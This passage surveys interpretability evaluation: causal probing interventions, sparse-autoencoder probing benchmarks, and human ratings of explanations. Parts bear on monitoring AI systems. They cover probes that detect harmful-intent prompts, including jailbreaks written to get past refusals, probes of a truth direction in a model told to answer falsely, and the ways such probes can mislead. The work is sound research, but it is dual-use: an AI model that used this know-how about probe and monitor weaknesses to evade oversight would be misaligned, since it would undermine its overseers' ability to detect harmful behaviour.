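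The results for depth and the matching bracket differ sharply, but they come from different kinds of intervention. Masking a link blocks everything that travels along it, while projection removes only what a probe found. When Sharma and colleagues projected out the probe's direction for the current open bracket, the effect was also much smaller than 0.967. Projecting out even a quantity that the network certainly needs therefore had a limited effect, which makes the null result for depth less convincing.

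Another test showed that the decoded geometry does contribute to the attention. An attention score compares a query $q = W_Q h$ from the closing position with a key $k = W_K h$ from an earlier one. Sharma and colleagues translated the probe's directions into query and key space and removed them there. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions reduced attention to the matching bracket by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89. Keeping only those dimensions also impaired the attention, so they were necessary but not sufficient. They compared these drops with the weak effect of ordinary projection, but not with the effect of removing random query and key directions, so it remains uncertain how specific the effect is.

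Part of the discrepancy may be due to timing, because the probes read activations from the final layer, after the attention has already found the matching bracket. Removing a direction there would come too late to disturb that search. The accuracy also measured only whether the network chose the right type of closing bracket, which does not require depth. Depth determines when a string may end and when it must start closing. The experiment supports the conclusion that the final choice of bracket does not depend on the depth directions in the last layer, but it does not show that the network makes no use of depth.

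Sharma and colleagues repeated the work with simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject despite intervening nouns. In three of four training runs, masking one link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the network's first layer, and only masking both layers made the network fail.

### Editing the board in Othello

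Removing the decoded information tests whether the network gets worse, which can happen for many reasons. Editing the information allows a more specific prediction, because the experimenter can work out in advance what the network should output if it uses the edited information.

The best-known success used a network trained on Othello transcripts, like the one Rofin and colleagues studied. Othello players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) adjusted an activation until its probes decoded a different colour on a chosen square, then let the network finish its computation. The network's predicted moves shifted to those that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for arrangements of discs that could never arise in play, so the network was unlikely to be recalling a similar game.

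Those probes were small neural networks. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that linear probes also work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network receives both players' moves in one sequence, so labels defined relative to the current player apply in the same way at every move. Nanda and colleagues could then change the predicted moves with simple vector arithmetic along the probe's directions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since examined the question in a range of other language models.

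Editing a square changes which moves are legal in a specific way, and general damage to the network would not produce matching changes in its predictions across many boards. Predictions that match are therefore stronger evidence of use than a drop in accuracy. This evidence only covers squares that affect the next move, though, and Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that the network represents other squares for different reasons.

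### Taking a truth probe apart

In a large language model, a probe's direction may combine many features, only some of which affect the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for those features in the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. The direction still distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

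They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break the activations down. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i).$$

One ranking ordered the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, their alignment with the probe. The other ordered them by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ would affect the margin between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. That is well above chance, but most of the features most aligned with the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

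To test the features directly, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted their contributions, $\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features produced a relative shift of 0.24 in the probe's score, compared with 0.05 for the shared features.

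The ordering was the same across five resamples of the data, but the difference was smaller on held-out statements, where shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the last features added pushed the answer the other way.

Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. The sixteen features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.1% of answers, compared with 17.6% for sixteen chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's score, which also depends on how strongly they activate.

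In a run of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model honest. The features seem to supply evidence for answering "True", and the model answers "False" more often without them. The study covers one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings.

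### Incomplete and unselective changes

All these experiments assume that the intervention changed the intended property and nothing else, but both parts of this assumption can fail. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can put weight on a correlated property, so projecting out the probe's direction may remove some of that property too. INLP can also leave part of the intended property behind because it finds only linear information.

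Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. They used separate probes as inspectors and fitted them to different data from the probes that guided the interventions. Completeness measures whether an inspector now finds what the intervention was supposed to produce. After an edit from singular to plural, it should give "plural" a probability of 1. After a removal, it should give all $k$ possible values the same probability. If $\hat{P}$ is the inspector's output, $P^*$ the intended output and $\delta$ the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), then

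$$C_{\text{edit}} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*), \qquad C_{\text{removal}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*).$$

Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes an inspector's reading of some other property. It is 1 if the reading stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as possible. This is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is based on control tasks. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, $R = 2CS/(C+S)$, so an intervention that does nothing has zero reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

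The test case was verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy", so the target property was the number of the subject. The property to leave alone was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". These are the scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
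| INLP (linear removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (linear edit) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear edit) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

With two possible values, completeness is 0.33 if the inspector still gives one of them a probability of about 0.83. By this measure, much of the information that INLP was supposed to remove was still readable. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of flattening it onto them. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before this edit and the wrong one almost every time after it. This is good evidence that BERT uses the subject's number at that layer.

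Canby and colleagues give a reason to treat the low scores for removal with caution. The word "boys" naturally produces a plural activation, but no English noun produces an activation with its number removed. The probes used to check the removal were not trained on such activations, so their confident predictions may partly be mistakes. The same problem affects the network's later layers, which also receive an activation that no sentence would produce.

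No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, so a method validated at the last layer may be a poor choice for the middle layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the small model Pythia-70M. Its new editing method reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods in all but one set of grammatical tests.

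### Two pathways to the same answer

A perfectly clean removal can still give the wrong impression if the network has a spare route to its answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network small enough to work through by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

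| Intervention | Output when $X=0$ | Output when $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating $A$ and $B$ together breaks the network on every input where $X = 1$. A researcher who ablates them one at a time sees no change and might wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

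A researcher who instead looks for the smallest set of units that reproduces the behaviour finds two answers, $A$ alone and $B$ alone. The researcher cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation, because they are equally simple and swapping the units leaves the network unchanged.

Setting each unit to 1 in turn shows that both affect the output. If only $B$ mattered, setting $A$ to 1 would have no effect, but it changes the output from 0 to 1 whenever $X = 0$. The same holds for $B$, so only an explanation that includes both units predicts every row of the table. This edit is a form of activation patching, because $A$ would be 1 in a run with the other input.

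Larger networks behave similarly. Ablating a seemingly important component sometimes changes little because other components compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. The fourth network in Sharma and colleagues' sentence experiment is a mild example. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after amnesic probing does not show that the information is unused. Removing several candidates together, or editing them instead, can reveal some hidden routes. But as Méloux and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the routes in a large network, where a spare route may operate only in some contexts.

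### Patches that create their own pathway

Editing has the opposite weakness, because it can make a direction look important when the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for patching along a single direction or a small subspace. An extension of the film classifier shows how it can happen. Suppose the last activation has three numbers and the network returns

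$$p(\text{positive}) = \sigma(3h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2 + 6h_3).$$

Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, and $h_3$ is always 0. The output does not depend on $h_2$. It would respond to a change in $h_3$, but $h_3$ is constant, so the verdict comes entirely from $h_1$.

A probe along the direction $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ classifies every review correctly, because it reads $h_2$. Patching the component along $v$ from a favourable review, (1, 1, 0), into an unfavourable one, (−1, −1, 0), gives (−1, 0, 1) and raises the network's output from 0.05 to 0.95. An ordinary run makes no use of $v$, even though the probe and the patch both seem to show that the network represents sentiment along it. The output changes because the patch converts part of the difference in $h_2$, which has no effect on the output, into a change in $h_3$, which has a large effect.

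Amnesic probing would fail here as well, since projecting out $v$ moves the output to 0.5 for both reviews. Patching $h_2$ and $h_3$ separately exposes the problem, because neither patch changes the output. In a real network, finding the right way to split a direction is much harder.

How often this happens in practice is disputed. Developers of one such patching method replied that explanations everyone would consider correct can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and they attributed the reported cases to how the experiments were trained and evaluated. Their objection concerns how to recognise an illusion, and the toy network still shows that a successful patch does not rule one out.

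### Mappings that do the work themselves

Some researchers test a whole algorithm at once. They propose a simple causal model of the task, map each of its variables to some part of the network's activations, and patch those parts from one run into another. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how often the network's answers then match the causal model's predictions.

The score depends on which mappings the researcher allows. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network, even one with random weights, to the causal model being tested. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a powerful probe can learn a task itself. A high score also doesn't exclude rival explanations, because an incompatible causal model may score just as well.

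Allowing only linear mappings limits this freedom but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Canby and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that assumption in earlier layers, where their nonlinear edits were more reliable. A fairer test would apply the same family of mappings to randomised networks and measure how much better the trained network does.

### Harding's conditions for representation

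Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

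Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, because philosophers disagree about the details. Probing provides evidence about the first, while amnesic probing and patching provide evidence about the second, subject to the difficulties described above. Whether a model uses information depends on the task, so whether it represents something also depends on the task.

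Experiments on use do not usually test for misrepresentation. Researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes, and one natural explanation of a failure is that the model had the wrong value for some property and processed the input accordingly. The edited Othello boards are an example. When the activation encodes a white disc on a square that actually holds a black one, the network predicts moves that fit the false board.

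Harding gives the example of a version of BERT that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. If a probe decodes "verb" from the activation at that word, that would support the explanation, but the error could still have another cause. The evidence would be stronger if the researcher edited the activation to encode a noun, without changing anything else, and BERT then classified the sentence as grammatical.

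## Probing tasks as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against one. Some have instead tested SAEs on classification tasks already done with linear probes. They train one classifier on SAE features and another on the raw activations, with the same labels, and compare the two on new texts.

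The test is based on the assumption that if each SAE feature is a unit the model itself computes with, a concept such as harmful intent should depend on only a few features, perhaps for violence or deception. A classifier that uses only those features has few weights to fit and so needs few examples, whereas one on raw activations has thousands of weights. The smaller classifier also has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training texts, so it should transfer better to different texts.

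SAE features contain no more information than the activations they come from, so with plenty of clean data, a probe on the raw activations should do at least as well as a probe on the features. Any advantage from using SAE features should appear when data are scarce or of poor quality.

### How sparse probing works

Sparse probing restricts the classifier to $k$ of the SAE's features, out of a pool that may contain sixteen thousand or a million. A researcher runs labelled texts through the frozen model and passes an activation from each text, often the one at the last token, through the SAE. This gives every feature a strength on every text. For each feature $i$, the researcher then takes the average strength over the training texts that have the property, $m_i^{+}$, and over those that lack it, $m_i^{-}$, and computes the gap between them:

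$$\Delta_i = \lvert m_i^{+} - m_i^{-} \rvert.$$

The $k$ features with the largest differences go into a logistic regression, and the rest play no part. For the film classifier, the figures might look like this:

| Feature | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | $\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about pacing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Praise for the acting | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Names of directors | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

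With $k = 2$, the probe uses the first two features. With $k = 1$, it uses only the feature for complaints about pacing, and will probably miss a negative review about something else. A low $k$ therefore tests whether one feature matches the concept, while a high $k$ tests whether the SAE has kept the relevant information at all. The SAE learns without labels, but the sparse probe needs them to choose its features and to weight them.

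### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared sparse probes that used 16 or 128 features with five methods on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

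Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses the method with the best validation score for each task, then evaluates it on test data. They ran the simulation with the baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

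That much was expected, so they made the conditions harder:

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated, altered or made harder, on 8 tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

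In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the experimenters translated the test texts into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

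Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce such a result. When both used only the last token, their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over the whole text while the baselines still used one token. When an attention probe was added so that the baselines could use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

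SAE features did better on a dataset with bad labels. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. On the sentences with disputed labels, a classifier built on one SAE feature agreed with the majority considerably more often than logistic regression did. The classifier may have too few weights to learn the labelling mistakes. The original argument predicted this kind of benefit, but it did not extend to random label noise across the other datasets.

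### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a narrower test on a task with an obvious use. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, they trained probes to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Each prompt's label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

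They made both harmful and harmless prompts harder to classify. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for an innocuous task, such as counting the words. The 3,850 test prompts for the shifted condition came from different collections than the 4,046 training prompts, and used jailbreaks and innocuous requests that were absent from training.

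A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on the shifted prompts. The best single SAE feature was clearly worse. Probes on five or more features closed most of the gap. They were almost perfect on prompts like those in training but transferred less well than the linear probe, although the team had predicted they would transfer better. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

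The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe. While inspecting SAE features, the team found that one that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the classes, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences from the data, which helped the linear probe because it would presumably have learned to rely on them.

Probes on the SAEs' reconstructed activations did slightly worse than probes on the originals, so imperfect reconstruction explains part of the SAEs' poorer performance. The team could not tell whether the rest arose because the SAEs had failed to learn the concept or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority and work on subjects such as models trained to deceive. They called the probing result disheartening but insufficient on its own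 to justify this decision. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Two members of the team also co-wrote the study of 113 datasets, so the evidence is not fully independent.

### SAEBench and the reliability of its scores

Developers also need to compare SAEs with each other, and many use SAEBench for this. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight scores in four groups:

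- **Concept detection:** sparse probing on 35 tasks, and a check for feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with S" fails on some words because more specific features have taken them over.
- **Interpretability:** how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written label.
- **Reconstruction:** how well the original model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activation.
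- **Disentanglement:** four tests of whether changing a few features affects one concept and spares others.

Developers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features, which is what SAE training optimises. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that this measure did not reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, were slightly worse at reconstruction but led on five of the eight scores at the usual levels of sparsity. Sparse probing scores barely differed between designs, and simpler methods beat all the SAEs on some of the tasks.

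In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, audited its scores. Two of the disentanglement tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as an SAE received more training. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Matryoshka SAEs had scored best on five tests, including these two, so their lead is less secure than it first appeared.

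Sparse probing was the most reliable score in the audit when it used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. In repeated runs on the same SAE with $k = 1$, the smallest meaningful difference in accuracy was 0.004, compared with 0.035 for SAEBench's original five datasets. The original version could not rank four variants of one design, because a different variant scored highest with each of three training seeds.

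A repeatable probing score can still be too easy to do well on. Chanin also used artificial activations built from known features to measure how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones. With $k = 16$, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs could therefore reach near-perfect probing accuracy even when their directions were far from the true ones.

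Tests with randomised SAEs show the same weakness. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed one of the two at random values and trained the rest. In one comparison, the best single feature classified concepts with 70% accuracy in a fully trained SAE, 70% in one with a random decoder and 65% in one with a random encoder.

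The random decoder is a weak control here, because a sparse probe uses only the feature strengths, which the encoder could still learn. The random encoder is more informative. It scored 65%, the same as Karvonen and colleagues got by probing raw coordinates of the activation at the same layer of the same model. Chance is 50%, so the random encoder achieved about three quarters of the trained SAE's lead over chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since among tens of thousands some will match almost any concept by accident.

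### Personal data at Rakuten

SAE probes have also outperformed the alternatives in a comparison for commercial use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agent of Rakuten, a Japanese company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, could not train on real customer data for privacy reasons, so it trained on messages written by a language model and tested on real ones, in English and Japanese.

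On the real messages, probes on SAE features found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes when an item had to match exactly, and better when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire was reporting on its own product, but it published the unflattering comparison with the fine-tuned model. It suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones: a larger shift between training and test data, an SAE with fewer features, a task that labels individual tokens, and text in Japanese, which the underlying model handles less well. The SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data, which gives the last reason some support. The winning probe was a random forest, which can combine many features, so its success is not evidence that a few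 features capture the concept.

### Whether the benchmark is fair to SAEs

The choice of layer may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for every task because the baselines did best there. A model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer and with many at another. In the second case, a probe on the full activation can still combine all the features, while a probe limited to 16 cannot. Testing each method at its own best layer would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap, though nothing suggests it would reverse the result.

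A deeper objection is that the labels encode human concepts, while an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts. One reader of the DeepMind team's post imagined that the model has a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which matches harmful intent in nearly all cases. An SAE that found this concept would score lower than a linear probe fitted to the human definition, but it would predict the model's behaviour better. The reader proposed predicting that behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse, instead of the human labels.

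This defence cannot explain every loss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built by adding known features together, so the concepts to detect are the features that generated the data. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, where F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The best SAE reached about 0.88 because it had not learned the true features well enough.

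Even when a linear probe outperforms an SAE, it may not be the right tool. When a model represents more concepts in an activation than the activation has dimensions, a straight boundary between concepts can become curved. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows in a small example that a linear probe can fit the combinations of concepts in its training data but fail on a new combination. SAEs also failed in this example, but sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately for each input, recovered the concepts.

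### Whether a classifier counts as interpretability

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned how to interpret the DeepMind result. He argued that a linear probe is an ordinary classifier if someone uses only its classifications and doesn't examine the direction it found, so it should count as a baseline from outside interpretability. Its success suggests that the task did not need interpretability. Marks also doubted that even a perfect SAE would outperform the probe, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the features are.

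A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so a method that does it badly has a shortcoming. They added that a small gap would have been tolerable, but a large one suggests that the SAE has not found the right concepts.

Marks has the stronger case about explanation, because a linear probe can flag harmful prompts without anyone learning how the model recognises them. Marks proposed that a fair test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by excluding those that look irrelevant. Excluding features this way could remove the influence of gender from a classifier of professions without data labelled for gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on the best-known example.

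Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar, using language models instead of people. One model labelled the eight features in a probe and another ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for a task about matching questions to answers. Both gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

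Supporters of SAEs also point to uses where nobody knows the concept beforehand. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all concern known concepts and so don't count against using SAEs for discovery. The question marks in the DeepMind data are a small example of such a discovery. Simpler methods can sometimes make similar discoveries. An SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that machine-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop. They later reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most. The SAE has the advantage of offering many separate features to inspect instead of the probe's single direction.

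### Good scores and side effects

As with any probe, an SAE can score well on this benchmark even if the model uses none of the chosen features, and it can score poorly even if its features describe the model correctly. Testing whether the model uses the features requires intervening on them.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and could make any two of these concepts correlate in the training data. Probes tracked the concepts better than the best SAE features did, at correlations between concepts of up to 0.9. Each concept was generally spread over about ten SAE features, even though most features predicted only one concept and so looked cleanly separated.

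Mueller and colleagues then increased the top feature for each concept and measured how the model's final layer changed. They defined selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the summed effects on the unrelated ones. For Gemma-2-2B, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.67 across SAEs, so the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. Each side effect could still be small, since the sum covers several concepts. The experimenters had also set the features to five times their highest normal strength. Even so, the features had separated cleanly in the correlational tests, which did not reveal these side effects.

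## What people's ratings and preferences measure

The other common way to support an interpretability method is to show people its explanations and ask what they think of them. The participants are often crowdworkers recruited through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and paid a few dollars each. Some researchers recruit people with relevant training, and others use a small number of volunteers, such as the 20 in the *LLM4Trust* (2026) user study. Other researchers have a language model rate the explanations instead of people.

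Each participant sees an input, the model's output and usually an explanation, and then answers questions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, studied an AI that judges how fatty a meal is. They asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements such as these:

- Understanding: "I understand how the AI made this recommendation."
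- Trust: "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food."
- Helpfulness: "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content."

They also showed participants two kinds of explanation and asked which they preferred. To catch inattentive participants, they asked questions such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 28 of 313 people because of their answers.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that many studies compare a model's explanation with one that a person has given for the same decision, which requires no ratings. For the disappointed film review, annotators might mark "meandering", "inarticulate" and "disappointing". If the three darkest words in a heat map are "disappointing", "ultimately" and "meandering", two of the three match. The score falls whenever the model reasons differently from the annotators, even if the heat map shows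 the model's reasoning correctly. Suppose the network had classified the review as positive because it contains the word "technology". A faithful heat map would shade "technology" and score zero. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human labels of any kind to test faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that people often explain the same decision differently, for example when they judge whether a post is hate speech, so comparing against a single person's explanation can also give good explanations low scores.

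### What a rater can see

Raters cannot check an explanation against the network's computation, so a true explanation and a false one can get the same rating. For example, two classifiers might label the same film review negative, one because of its adjectives and the other because of its length. A heat map that highlights the word "disappointing" correctly explains only the first classifier, but it will get the same ratings for both. Recruiting more raters makes the average rating more precise, but it doesn't show which classifier the heat map correctly explains.

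One response is to build the explanation into the model. In some networks, a selector picks words from the text and a predictor receives only those words, so the highlighted words are the predictor's entire input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show that the highlighted words can still hide the reason for the verdict. In their invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A selector that has learned to imitate the words people mark could reach a verdict because of "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same verdict. A reader would find the highlight sensible and never learn that the verdict came from "Iran".

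Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether real highlights contain hidden signals. A classifier that received only the positions of the highlighted words, not the words themselves, predicted one such network's verdicts on IMDb film reviews with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that highlights can carry information about the verdict that no rater would notice, though Jacovi and Goldberg caution that it does not prove that the predictor uses the positions.

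### Saliency maps from randomised networks

Saliency maps, which are heat maps over images, illustrate the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random values, block by block from the output layer down to the input, and computed new maps at every stage. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises a bird should change as the weights are replaced.

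The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Maps of the plain gradient did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and for the product of gradient and input. A viewer could still make out the bird in these maps after the experimenters had reset several blocks, and the ranking of pixels by importance stayed similar if it ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When the ranking took this into account, its correlation with the original dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

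The formula for the product of gradient and input suggests why the picture survives. The importance of pixel $i$ is

$$E_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's value and $S$ the score of the class. Wherever $x_i$ is zero, $E_i$ is zero too, whatever the gradient. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, only the digit's own pixels can light up, so even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, gives pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

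In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation's map still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, which an onlooker could easily accept as a reason for answering "zero". The researchers inspected the maps themselves and ran no rating study, so they did not measure how often the maps would fool people.

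Later work disputes what failing the test shows about a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained separate networks to recognise different ones. Guided Backpropagation then passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's. The plain gradient passed as well, so the paper concludes that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the results also depend on how the experimenter randomises the weights. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). These objections don't make a map's appearance better evidence, because a network that has learned nothing can still produce a convincing map.

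### Misleading explanations of a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations designed to mislead people and measured how people reacted to them. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use in bail decisions. The clearest answers were to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

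The researchers wrote three explanations of this model, each a set of if-then rules. An explanation's fidelity is the share of defendants for whom its rules give the same decision as the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Shown to the student | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
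|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | absent | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The misleading explanations could match the model's decisions because facts about people are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. Suppose a permitted fact $x_1$ always equals a prohibited fact $x_2$. If the model outputs "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$ and the explanation predicts "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$, they agree on every case, although the explanation names the wrong fact. A probe that reads a nuisance attribute can be fully accurate for the same reason.

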